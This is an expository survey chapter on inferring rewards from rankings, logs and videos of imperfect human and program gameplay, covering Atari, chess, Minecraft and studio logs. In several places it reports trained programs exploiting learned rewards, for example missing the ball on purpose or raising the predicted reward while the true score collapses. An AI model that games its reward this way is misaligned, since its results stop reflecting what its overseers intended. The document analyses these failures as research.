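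AlphaStar also used human games to construct a second reward, in addition to the one for winning. It received this reward for following build orders from human games. A build order is the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. The second reward is useful because an opening with expensive buildings may help only much later, and a program that learns by trial and error might stop using it before then.

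This additional reward measures how closely the program matches what a person built, without accounting for why the person built it. Suppose a player builds three barracks because he sees that his opponent has few defences. A program rewarded for building the same three barracks will build them against a well-defended opponent too, unless the reward for winning outweighs the additional reward. If the build order came from a beginner, the program would be rewarded for repeating an inefficient opening. The rating filter therefore affects the quality of the reward as well as of the moves that the program copies.

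The reward is also specific to StarCraft II, since a bonus for building barracks early would mean nothing in a game without barracks. In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) class AlphaStar as a specialist and distinguish its kind of success from the ability to transfer to unfamiliar games.

### What ratings leave out

A rating estimates how often an account wins, so it may not match the skill of the person who made a particular move. New Lichess accounts start at 1500, according to *Maia-2* (2024), so a master who opens a second account starts with the same rating as someone who has just learned the rules. A researcher can leave out each account's first games, but this also removes some of the evidence about how beginners learn.

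Lichess labels accounts that use its official interface for bots, so they are easy to remove. A person who secretly copies moves from Stockfish has no such label. Their rating will rise, but their moves will look nothing like those of a human with that rating. Dziwniel and Lu mention that sites can flag games that are too strong by using programs that predict human moves. Such a program may have been trained on some games with undetected cheating, and someone who consults Stockfish only once or twice in a game would be harder to spot.

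Results can also be wrong or misleading. An outage after a fire at a data centre left some games from 12 March 2021 with incorrect results. A game may be recorded as lost on time whether the player thought for too long or closed the browser in a winning position. Clock times can help distinguish the two, since a player who used the last eight minutes on one obvious recapture had probably left.

Even a correct rating doesn't show that a player was trying to win. Someone who tests a bad opening for a month will lose rating points just like someone who has become worse at chess. In June 2020, and at times before March 2016, Lichess let some players play rated games against themselves. In such a game, the player may have made one side lose on purpose. That side's moves would then be very good evidence of what the player wanted, if the learner knew to reverse the reward.

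## Atari: rewards learned from ranked play

If someone can rank attempts at a task, a learner can infer a reward from them without an expert or a model of people's mistakes. The learner looks for a reward function that gives the better attempts higher totals. In rated chess, the ratings already provide a rough ranking, but elsewhere it has to come from a score or from people who watch the recordings.

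Researchers tested much of this idea on Atari games, made for a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. The games are quick to simulate, and most keep a score. Researchers can hide the score while one program learns a reward, train a second program to pursue that reward, and then use the score to check how well the second program plays.

### A reward that explains the ranking

In 2019, Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. A neural network gives each situation a reward, and the total R for a trajectory is the sum over its situations. The predicted probability that trajectory j is better than trajectory i is

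exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

This is the softmax choice model with β = 1, applied to two trajectories instead of two moves. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct order. Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum of these losses.

Suppose the network gives the worse of two games a total of 2 and the better one a total of 3. The probability of the correct order is then 73%, and the loss is −log(0.73), or 0.31. If the totals were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. If the better game led by 3 instead of 1, the loss would be 0.05.

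A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour in ordinary reward inference, but here it has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so training moves away from it. The ranking also rules out the explanation that a player wants to lose and is very bad at losing, because someone has said which games are better. That judgement is an assumption about what is worth wanting, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. The judgement comes from whoever made the ranking, and the players may have wanted something else.

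Ranking also helps with mistakes that many players share. In the earlier chess example, novices fall into a trap 70% of the time, and a learner that assumes softmax choice infers that they like it. If the better-ranked games contain fewer falls into the trap, a ranking-based learner infers that the trap is bad. If falls are equally common in good and bad games, the ranking gives no evidence about the trap, which is still better than the wrong answer. But ranked games can't reveal a mistake that every player in them makes.

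The sizes of rewards are harder to learn than their order. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) learned rewards from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. They point out that comparing a reward of 10 with one of 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100, so the learner needs other clips with rewards in between to infer the size of the gap. In the submarine game Seaquest, their comparisons failed to convey how much more it was worth to collect all the divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies.

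T-REX also learns from clips. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, from only 12 ranked games. Twelve games form only 66 pairs, so ranking them takes little work. Some labels are wrong because a clip from the better game sometimes shows worse play, but the large number of clip pairs helps stop the network from memorizing a few games.

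### Weak programs and weak people

For their main Atari experiment, Brown and colleagues trained a program on the true score and saved copies of it at intervals. They used games played by 12 of these partly trained copies as demonstrations and ranked the games by true score. They then trained a new program for 50 million frames on the reward learned from the ranked games.

| Game | Best demonstration | Program trained with T-REX |
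|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The new program beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It also beat two imitation methods of the time in seven games. These results are historically important because they showed that a program could learn from bad play and end up playing much better. The figures slightly overstate the method's performance, since each is the best of three training runs.

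A high score doesn't always mean the learned reward was right. In Qbert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, but the program found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner.

Brown and colleagues then repeated the test with games played by human novices. The games came from the Atari Grand Challenge, a collection that Kurin and colleagues published in 2017. Brown and colleagues removed games with duplicate scores, sorted the rest by true score and chose 12 for each title.

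| Game | Best novice game | Average novice game | Program trained with T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818 | 551 |
| Qbert | 875 | 440 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864 | 20,000 |

Two games appear in both tables, so we can roughly compare simulated and human non-experts. In Space Invaders, the novices scored slightly less than the partly trained programs, and T-REX did about equally well with either. In Qbert, T-REX scored about a fifth as much when trained on the human games as on the programs' games, but the higher score depended on the trick with the enemy. Two games are very little evidence, but neither suggests that the method fails on human play when the ranking is correct.

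The failures came in games where the player must get through a maze while balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. Hero is also this type of game. The reward may not be the only problem, because a program that starts from random play may never reach the situations that a good reward function would score highly. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues made no progress with comparisons alone, but they did when their program began by imitating an expert's games.

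### Rankings with mistakes in them

If a log has no scores, someone has to rank its trajectories, and people make mistakes. Brown and colleagues first simulated such mistakes by swapping neighbouring trajectories in a ranking for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

Crowd workers then watched pairs of the partly trained programs' Atari games and judged which showed better performance. Six workers judged each pair, and the most common answer became the label. The labels agreed with the true score for 59% of pairs in the racing game Enduro and 88% in Breakout. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, including Beam Rider, where only 63% of labels were right, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro.

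The harm from ranking mistakes evidently depends on their type as well as their number. Random mistakes mostly shrink the gap in learned reward between good and bad play. Judges who share a wrong idea of good play do more harm, because the learned reward is then higher for the wrong behavior.

Ibarz and colleagues saw this with paid annotators who had no background in the research. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, though the game's score doesn't penalize death, and the program became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program could sometimes gain by missing the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart. These labels were wrong by the game's score, but an annotator may reasonably think that dying is bad.

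Brown and colleagues also tried a ranking that required no human judgment. For the simulated robots, they sorted trajectories by when the training program had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most of their tests. Human players' trajectories could be sorted the same way if the game log had dates, but people improve less dependably than a program in training.

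### Making a ranking by adding noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for ranked demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to imitate unranked demonstrations. It then runs the policy several times with increasing amounts of noise in its actions and ranks the runs by noise level, assuming that more noise means worse play. Finally, it applies T-REX to this ranking to learn a reward.

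The learner can then compare what happens at different noise levels. If a racing car leaves the road more often as the noise increases, leaving the road is probably bad. A feature that stays the same at every level, such as the colour of the sky, probably doesn't matter. Brown and colleagues report that programs trained this way significantly outperformed the demonstrator in simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

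They also prove when a learned reward is certain to beat the demonstrator. The difference between the best possible total and the demonstrator's total must exceed

d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, γ is the discount on later rewards, and d measures how far the situations that the new program visits differ from those the best program would visit. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the second term is 2. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the best possible total is at most 100, and a demonstrator who falls short of the best by 10 does so by much more than the second term. With e = 0.1, the term rises to 20, which is more than the shortfall, so the guarantee no longer holds. A weak demonstrator is therefore easier to beat for a given error in the reward, though learning an accurate reward from one is likely to be harder.

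They also show why rankings are so informative. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison rules out some combinations of weights. A random comparison halves the remaining combinations on average, so about seven rule out 99% of the original combinations. Drawing comparisons at random requires knowing the true reward, so D-REX uses its noisy runs as a substitute.

D-REX needs the demonstrations to be better than random play and the clone to get steadily worse as noise increases. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that the second condition may fail in more complex tasks. The first can also fail. The clone of human NetHack players did barely better than random key presses, so adding noise would hardly have made it worse.

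Shared mistakes cause a less obvious problem. A clone of the chess novices chooses the quiet move over the trap 30% of the time. This rises to 40% if half of its choices between the two are made at random, and to 50% if all of them are. Noise makes the clone worse in most positions but better in this one. D-REX treats whatever becomes more common with noise as bad, so it would tend to infer that the quiet move is bad and the trap is good. Even if the overall ranking were correct, the inferred reward would still contain the novices' mistake.

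### Features that go along with good play

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show why one game was better than another. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to reach a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses CoinRun as an example of how programs trained on such levels can learn to run right rather than to reach the coin. A reward learned from ranked games would be ambiguous in the same way, because the better runs also go further right. Since more games on the same levels would have the same problem, it would help to add a few levels with the coin on the left.

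*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), by Tien and colleagues, was the first systematic study of this problem for rewards learned from comparisons. On three benchmark tasks, the learned rewards failed to capture what made behaviour good, and programs trained on them didn't behave as intended. According to the study, the outcome depends on what information the learner receives about each situation and on noise and bias in people's judgements.

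A reward model can easily learn to use the length of a game. Suppose the worse of two games lasts 100 screens and the better one 150. A reward of 0.02 for every screen gives totals of 2 and 3, the same as in the first example, so the loss is also the same. A program trained to maximize this reward would try to survive as long as possible, even if it never scored a point.

T-REX mostly avoids this by comparing clips of equal length. But in each pair, the clip from the better game starts no earlier than the other. Brown and colleagues found that this improved results, partly because it encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. It also pushes the network towards favouring anything that appears late in a game, as the elapsed-time reward for NetHack did.

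They also hid the score and the number of lives, so that the network couldn't read the score off the screen. In some games they had to hide more, such as the car's position in the race in Enduro, the oxygen meter in Seaquest, and the power level and inventory in Hero. Someone who knows the game can list what to hide. But in a modern online game, skilled players may wear rarer armour or use different settings, and a learned reward could favour these without anyone noticing.

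### Programs that exploit a learned reward

A program that optimizes a learned reward will reach situations that the ranked games don't cover, and it tends to find situations where the reward is mistakenly high.

Ibarz and colleagues tested this directly by freezing reward models from successful runs and using them to train new programs from scratch. Normally, their annotators kept comparing clips while the program learned, so the reward model kept changing. The frozen models did not clearly help in any game, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the results were much worse, and the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed.

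Ibarz and colleagues found that programs kept exploiting loopholes only when the feedback had stopped. While feedback continued, clips of the exploitation turned up among the comparisons, and the annotator marked them down.

A reward learned once from a log is frozen in the same way. The players add no new games, and the logged games contain no examples of the strange behaviour that a later program might discover. Someone could still compare clips of the program's play, but the reward would then no longer come only from cheap data.

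In some runs of the same study, Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a professional game tester played better than the program did in its early play, so they automatically labelled the tester's clips as better. This helped in the three games that are hardest to explore. It hurt in Breakout, because the tester played poorly and never used the best trick, tunnelling through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it.

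### Estimating each player's skill

If nobody has ranked the games but the log identifies the players, a learner can try to estimate each player's skill while it learns the reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani do this with IRLEED, which gives each demonstrator a personal rationality parameter β and a personal deviation ε from the shared reward. The learner compares how often each person reaches each situation with how often the current model predicts they will. It then adjusts the shared reward to reduce the differences, multiplying each person's difference by their β, so someone with a β of 3 counts three times as much as someone with a β of 1.

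A high β shows that a player is consistent, but she may still be bad at the game. A novice who falls into the same trap every time gets a high β, so the learner relies on her personal deviation to keep the mistake out of the shared reward. But the mathematics doesn't determine how to divide behaviour between the shared reward and the deviations. The learner could set the shared reward to zero and explain everything with deviations. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalize large deviations. If most players make the same mistake, the learner will probably put it in the shared reward, because that avoids a penalty for each of them.

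Their main test of the reward itself avoided this difficulty. In a small grid world, they simulated groups of five demonstrators and drew each one's deviations at random, with an average of zero. Each demonstrator had a systematic error, but the errors tended to cancel out within the group. Across 121 combinations of carelessness and bias, programs trained with IRLEED did 30.3% better on average than programs trained with a standard method that treats all demonstrators as the same expert.

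They also used human games from the Atari Grand Challenge, the collection that supplied the novice games for T-REX, but these players were skilled, averaging 1,801 in Space Invaders and 17,340 in Qbert. The trained program that supplied the other half of the data averaged 1,285 and 14,760.

| Games used for training | Space Invaders | Qbert |
|---|---|---|
| Trained program only | 768 | 8,049 |
| Humans only | 123 | 1,087 |
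| Both | 910 | 9,336 |

With human games alone, IRLEED reached only about 7% of the humans' scores. Beliaev and Pedarsani attribute this to the recordings, which came from screenshots of a web browser and differed from the simulator in colours and frame rate. With both sources, IRLEED did 17% better than the same method without the personal parameters. This suggests that it can use badly matched recordings, which is valuable for free data. It doesn't show that the method can learn from weak human players, because none of the players were weak. Beliaev and Pedarsani also didn't check whether the Atari rewards were right.

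### Weighting games by level of skill

A researcher who already knows roughly how good each group of players is does not need to estimate it. *SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) sorts demonstrations into levels, with a small expert group at the top. It uses the pairwise loss to learn a provisional reward that gives higher totals to trajectories from higher levels, and a second term to keep the rewards within each level similar. Each level's weight is its average provisional reward divided by the sum of the averages for all levels. If three levels average 6, 3 and 1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

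SPRINQL then learns a policy and a final reward from the recordings alone, so it is a form of offline reinforcement learning. It trains the policy to match the weighted mixture of demonstrations and keeps the final reward close to the provisional one. The weak players' games are still useful because they show what happens in situations that experts rarely enter.

The second term pulls the rewards within each level towards one another, which is a problem for human data. Weak chess players make many good moves, and the term gives those moves less credit than they deserve. The effect is smaller for moves that experts also play, since these appear in the top level too.

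Hoang and colleagues tested SPRINQL on simulated robots. For three walking robots, each test used 1,000 steps of expert data, 10,000 from a middle level and 25,000 from the lowest. Across these tests and three robot-arm tasks, SPRINQL averaged 67.7 on a scale where expert performance is roughly 100. Cloning all the data averaged 13.8, and the best competing method averaged 15.4. The researchers report that the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

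The weaker data came from adding random noise to an expert's actions, and random errors are the easiest kind to correct. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that SPRINQL needs large amounts of weaker data with clearly identified skill levels. Rated games come close to providing this, but a public NetHack server doesn't.

### From ranked games to a fixed log

T-REX learns its reward from recordings, but the program that pursues the reward still has to practise in the game. Sestini and colleagues removed this step in TROFI, which they designed with game studios' logs of mixed skill in mind. TROFI ranks some of the trajectories, learns a reward with T-REX's pairwise loss, and uses it to label every step in the log. It then trains a policy on the labelled log by maximizing

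λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first part favours actions with a high estimated value Q. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the recorded action a, since the log contains no evidence about what very different actions would do. λ sets the balance between them.

Sestini and colleagues evaluated TROFI on 12 datasets from simulated walking robots and one from a 3D game. Its scores totaled 1,051.9, compared with 1,026.4 for the same training with the true reward and 616.4 for cloning. Sestini and colleagues think the learned reward beat the true one because it was easier for the training method to work with. When they rescaled the true reward for one of the robots to look more like the learned one, performance on that robot also improved. TROFI's higher score therefore doesn't mean that it had learned a better description of the goal.

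The total is also higher because it uses the best result for each robot dataset, chosen after Sestini and colleagues had tried ranking 100%, 50%, 10% and 5% of the trajectories. When they ranked every trajectory, the robot scores added up to about 960, below the 992 for the true reward. That is still a good result for a method that wasn't given the reward for any individual step.

The choice of reward made little difference in the 3D game, where the task was to cross a city by riding an elevator, crossing a bridge and shooting through a wall. TROFI scored 34.5, the true reward 34.4 and cloning 33.8. A constant reward, which contains no information, scored 33.1. The penalty for leaving the recorded actions was probably enough to produce decent play by itself, so we can learn little from this test about the quality of the inferred reward.

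On a further set of tasks with a simulated robot hand, TROFI scored only 128.4 in total, while cloning scored 706.6. Training with the true reward gave only 124.0, so the learned reward didn't cause the low score. Using TROFI's reward with a different offline training method raised the total to 588.3, which suggests that even a good reward is of little use if the program can't learn to pursue it from a fixed log.

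Although player logs motivated Sestini and colleagues' work, their game data came from a program during its training, and the rankings came from the true reward. To imitate human judges, they randomly moved 20% of the ranked trajectories, which lowered the game score from 34.5 to 33.8. Real judges may instead all make the same mistake, as the annotators of Pong and Breakout did.

The tests of these methods on games and robots used different mixtures of real and simulated people.

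| Test | Who played | What supplied the order or skill level |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX, main Atari test | Partly trained programs | True score |
| T-REX, novice test | Human novices | True score |
| T-REX, crowd-worker test | Partly trained programs | Human judgements |
| IRLEED, Atari test | Skilled humans and a trained program | The method's own estimates |
| SPRINQL | Experts with added noise | Levels known in advance |
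| TROFI, 3D game | A program during training | True reward |

None of them had people rank the play of human novices, which is what a studio with an unlabelled log would have to do. Combining the two would be harder than using human rankings or novice play alone. One player may explore every street while another runs straight for the goal, and judges would have to decide which game is better before training could begin. They might also favour a flashy move that loses, which would build the novices' mistakes into the reward.

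Researchers could run a direct test with the Atari Grand Challenge by hiding the scores of the novice games, asking people to rank the games, and comparing the reward learned from the rankings with the true score. They could then repeat the test on games played by programs that score as high as the novices. If the human games gave a worse reward, the difference would show how much is missed by tests that use programs in place of people.

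## Modern video games: studio logs and internet recordings

Sestini and colleagues designed TROFI for the logs that game studios keep, but tested it on gameplay generated by a program. Researchers at Microsoft worked with a real studio log from Bleeding Edge, a 2020 online game in which two teams of four fight. The log includes every button the players pressed. Internet videos cover far more games and hours, but most don't show which buttons the players pressed.

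Recordings can also train a world model, which learns the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. Bad play harms a world model much less than it harms a clone or an inferred reward, because a recording of a novice walking off a ledge still shows correctly how the game responds to that action.

### A studio log with every button press

Bleeding Edge's servers saved matches as replay files, which contain the game's internal state and every player's controller inputs. Players could rewatch their matches for fun or to improve. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Muse*, the game records a match if the player agrees to the End User License Agreement.

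Muse is a world model that also predicts what players will do. Microsoft trained it on more than a billion images and controller actions, equivalent to over seven years of continuous play. Given one second of play, it can generate several minutes of what might follow. Microsoft designed it to help people try out game ideas. For this purpose, recordings of ordinary players are probably better training data than recordings of experts, since ordinary players will play the finished game.

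Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, used a smaller set of recordings from the same game, with 71,940 trajectories from 8,788 matches (9,875 hours of individual play). They didn't filter these by skill, and they expected a clone to pick up the habits of novices and malicious players too. Their clone predicts the next controller input from about the last three seconds of screen images.

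The researchers tested the clone on the opening seconds of a match. Players start on a small island and run to one of three jump pads, which throw them to different parts of the main island. The best route takes about ten seconds, and a program that presses buttons at random never reaches a pad. The clone reached one in 56% of 1,000 attempts. The researchers attributed the failures to differences between the log and the test. For example, the recorded players used thirteen characters, while the clone always played the same one.

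Further training on 300 successful human runs, 100 to each pad, raised the success rate to 89%. A program trained on those 300 runs alone failed about twice as often and was worse at getting back on course after drifting. The large log presumably gave the first program many examples of players going wrong and recovering, which is one benefit of non-expert play.

### Choosing one behaviour from the mixture

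The clone uses all three pads, as people do, but a designer might want a computer-controlled teammate that always takes the left one. A reward learned from the log can't reflect this preference, because the players didn't share it.

It might also fail to recover the preferences players did have. Which pad is best depends on where the opponents are. If each pad is best in a third of matches, and players pick the best one 90% of the time, each pad gets a third of the choices over the whole log. A learner that doesn't know where the opponents are will wrongly infer that players don't care which pad they take.

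The internal state in the replay files could help here, but it also includes things the player couldn't see. If he runs into an ambush behind a corner, a learner that assumes he knew the full state will infer that he didn't mind being ambushed. A studio log can contain too much information as well as too little, and the learner has to infer what was on the player's screen.

Jelley and colleagues instead learned the reward from the clone's own attempts. They had the clone make 1,000 attempts and compared these in pairs by a fixed rule. Reaching the chosen pad ranked above reaching another pad, which ranked above reaching none, and faster attempts ranked above slower ones of the same kind. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons with the pairwise loss that T-REX uses. About 100 comparisons were enough for the model to order more than 90% of new pairs correctly. Fifteen attempts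 give 105 pairs, and the researchers estimate that a person could judge 100 pairs in less than an hour.

The human log did improve the reward model in one way. The reward model was more accurate when it received the clone's internal description of the screen than when it received a random summary of the pixels, regardless of the number of comparisons. Apparently, predicting players' inputs had made the clone sensitive to the parts of the picture that matter.

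After about a day of practice with the learned reward, the program reliably reached the left pad. When the researchers made the right pad the goal instead, its success rate reached only about 40%. Only 1% of the earlier attempts that reached the right pad began at the starting points on the right-hand side, so the program almost never earned the reward from there. The 300 selected runs had made the clone more successful but less varied. The researchers solved this by first cloning the 20% of attempts with the highest learned reward, then letting the program practise.

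A rule made all the comparisons, so the experiment leaves out the disagreements and shared mistakes of human judges. The researchers also ranked the clone's attempts rather than the human players' own runs. The result is still useful to a studio because a log of mixed players can supply the skills, and a short list of comparisons can then select which to use.

### Minecraft videos and the missing keys

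Minecraft is a game with no fixed goal, in which players gather materials and build things in a world made of blocks. People have uploaded a lot of video of themselves playing it. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gathered about 270,000 hours of this video for *Video PreTraining (VPT)* by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners".

They kept about 70,000 hours, or roughly a quarter. Five crowd workers sorted 8,800 still images, at one cent per image, into clean footage, footage overlaid with things like logos or the player's face, and footage from other modes or games. A classifier trained on these labels then selected the clean stretches of video that lasted at least five seconds.

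The researchers needed an inverse dynamics model to recover the keys, so they paid contractors $20 an hour to play with a recorder running. The published results use about 4,500 hours of this play, which cost about $90,000, and the whole project spent about $160,000 on contractors. The inverse dynamics model was trained on 1,962 of those hours and predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly on contractor play it hadn't seen. Baker and colleagues later found that 100 hours ($2,000) would probably have been enough. At that rate, 70,000 hours of contractor play would have cost $1.4 million.

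Human contractors reach most of the situations that matter, but the random key-pressing used to train the NetHack model does not. This probably explains much of why the method worked so much better in Minecraft.

The resulting clone could chop down trees and turn the wood into planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, who were proficient players. Baker and colleagues then trained it further on one of two smaller collections. About 3,000 hours of videos that seemed to show the start of a new game multiplied its plank output by 6.1. About 420 hours of recordings, made for around $8,000 by contractors who had ten minutes to build a simple house, multiplied it by 59. Those contractors all had the same clear task.

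The hardest test was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which requires a long chain of other items first. The program could learn the skills from videos, but the researchers still had to define the goal by writing a reward by hand, with points for each item in the chain. A program that started from random play earned almost no reward. One that started from the clone of early-game videos made the pickaxe in 2.5% of its games, while contractors who had been trying to make one succeeded in 12%. No other program had made one at the time.

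### A reward from what players talk about

People who upload Minecraft videos often describe what they are doing. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, used this commentary to learn a reward. They collected more than 730,000 narrated videos and took from them 640,000 short clips, each with the words spoken at that moment. Their model, MineCLIP, gives a score z(v, g) to a clip v and a text g. Training pushes up the probability of matching each clip with its own words,

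exp(z(v, g)) / Σ exp(z(v, g′))

where the sum runs over the texts g′ on offer, including the right one. This has the same form as the softmax choice model, but it describes which words belong to a clip and not which action a player takes.

To train a program to milk a cow, the researchers wrote down the task and gave the program a higher reward the more the last 16 frames of its play looked like footage that people accompany with similar words. In eight tasks where the game can check success automatically, they added a bonus for succeeding. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

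| Task | MineCLIP and success bonus | Reward written by hand | Success bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

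MineCLIP averages 37%, compared with 45% for the handwritten rewards and 7% for the bonus alone. Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP and the handwritten rewards comparable because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. But with only eight tasks and results that varied widely between training runs, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and the gap on the sheep tasks is large. The evidence that MineCLIP improves on the bonus alone is much stronger.

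The method tolerates weak players because a beginner who chases a cow clumsily while talking about it still provides footage of a cow hunt. But the method doesn't infer what the players wanted, since the researcher names the goal. MineCLIP connects the words to the picture, which can go wrong when people talk about something other than what is on the screen, as when a player plans a dragon fight while digging a hole.

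Four further tasks, such as finding an ocean, had no automatic check, so MineCLIP both provided the reward and judged success. Fan and colleagues tested its judgments on 100 successes and 100 failures that people had selected for each task, and it agreed with them almost perfectly. This is good evidence that MineCLIP can judge ordinary attempts, but weaker evidence that it can judge a program trained to get high scores from it, because Ibarz and colleagues found that such programs reach situations where a learned reward is mistakenly high.

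The commentary could also help with reward inference itself, because players sometimes say what they are trying to do. A player who falls into lava and says she hadn't seen it has told us that the fall was a mistake. For *Game-TARS* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, paid annotators spoke their thoughts aloud while they played, at three or more key moments per minute. *Game-TARS* used the speech to train a program that reasons before it acts, but the same recordings might help to separate what players want from what they fail to notice. This would require assuming that people describe their aims honestly, which may be less true of someone entertaining an audience.

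### Controllers on the screen

Some players add a picture of a game controller to their videos, with each button lighting up as they press it. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) realised in *NitroGen* that these pictures show the inputs missing from ordinary gameplay video, and collected 71,000 hours of such video from 38,739 uploads by 818 people.

Their software first finds the controller by comparing 25 frames of each video with about 300 known designs. A neural network then identifies which buttons are lit and where the joysticks point from two consecutive frames. To train the network, the researchers created 8 million examples with known answers by pasting controllers with random inputs onto game footage. They also covered up the controller before training their clone, because it could otherwise have copied the buttons from the picture without learning to play.

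In tests on six games with known inputs, the network read the buttons correctly 96% of the time. This may overstate how well it reads the important moments when the buttons change. If the buttons change in one frame out of ten and all the errors fall on those frames, the network misreads 40% of the changes. The software that draws the controller also adds small delays. According to *Game-TARS*, delays are harmful because a program trained on actions paired with frames that already show their effects learns to recognise actions after the fact, not to choose them. The ByteDance team corrected its recordings by tracking the mouse cursor on the screen.

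Players can also change what the buttons do, so the same button may make a character jump in one video and dodge in another. Rewarding particular button presses would be meaningless across such videos, but a reward that depends only on the situation in the game would avoid the problem.

Magne and colleagues trained a clone on more than 1,000 games, without learning a reward, and then trained it further on a limited amount of data from a game it had never seen. With 30 hours of data from one role-playing game, it completed 52% more of the combat tasks and 25% more of the navigation tasks than a program trained on that data alone, but only 5% more of the tasks specific to that game. The clone therefore seems to carry over general skill at fighting and moving around.

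### Why the clones stood still

When Magne and colleagues trained on all 71,000 hours, their program predicted "no input" too often. Baker and colleagues had already had the same problem. The players in their recordings pressed nothing and left the mouse still 35% of the time, because they were waiting, thinking or fetching a glass of water. Early models trained to imitate them were often idle more than 95% of the time.

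One likely cause is that players' inputs repeat. In ByteDance's recordings, over 90% of actions are the same as the one before, so a program can be right over 90% of the time by repeating the previous action. A person who pauses to fetch water starts playing again on returning, but an unchanging screen gives the program no cue to restart.

Baker and colleagues found that predicting each key separately is another cause. Suppose that in some situation, players move forward and attack half the time, and move left and drop an item the other half. A program that treats the four keys as independent gives each a probability of 50%, so it presses none of them one time in 16, which the players never do.

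Magne and colleagues dealt with the fault by keeping only stretches in which the player used a button or joystick at least half the time. This left 55% of the data, or about 40,000 hours. Baker and colleagues removed frames without input, and later found that removing only runs of three or more such frames worked slightly better.

Idle time would also distort a learned reward. At Minecraft's 20 actions per second, a player who leaves the room for ten minutes appears to choose standing still 12,000 times in a row. A learner that treats these as choices will infer that the player values standing still highly. But deleting all idle time also deletes deliberate waiting, such as hiding until a monster has gone, and a reward learned from the remaining data would undervalue waiting.

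*Game-TARS* makes this objection to Baker and colleagues' filter and offers a compromise. The first action in a run of identical ones counts fully, the next counts half, the one after that a quarter, and so on, so a run of any length counts less than two separate actions. The ByteDance team applied this weighting to cloning. Reward learning could use it too, but the weighting would erase the difference between a player who waits three seconds and one who waits three minutes, which may be the best evidence of how much the player fears the monster.

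### Clips that someone chose to show

A studio's server records both dull and exciting matches, but people who upload clips choose what to show. In a hypothetical game, players can cross a gap by a safe staircase or a risky jump. In 1,000 attempts, players take the stairs 900 times and jump 100 times, and 5 of the jumps succeed. They then upload clips of four successful jumps, one failed jump and one walk down the stairs.

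| | All play | Uploaded clips |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings by jumping | 10% | 83% |
| Jumps that succeed | 5% | 80% |
| Fitted product for the jump over the stairs | −2.20 | 1.61 |

The last row is the rationality parameter times the gap in value, as in the chess examples. It has the wrong sign even if no one made a mistake. Unlike bad play alone, selection also distorts the world model, because the model learns that the jump usually works.

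A researcher who knew how often players upload each kind of event could correct for this. The one failed jump would count 95 times and the one walk down the stairs 900 times. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on two clips, so it would be unreliable without many more clips. The clips don't show the upload rates, but a studio with complete logs could calculate them.

Cuts cause a different problem. If an editor removes 20 minutes of digging, the player seems to jump from an empty cave to a chest full of iron in a single step, and an inverse dynamics model will assign an action to that step even though no single action caused the change. Cuts would also badly distort the elapsed-time reward that Bruce and colleagues learned for NetHack. At 20 steps per second, the true gap is 24,000 steps, which their formula turns into a target of 10.1. After the cut, the gap is one step and the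 target is 0.7. Since editors mostly remove slow and repetitive work, this reward would undervalue achievements that take patience.

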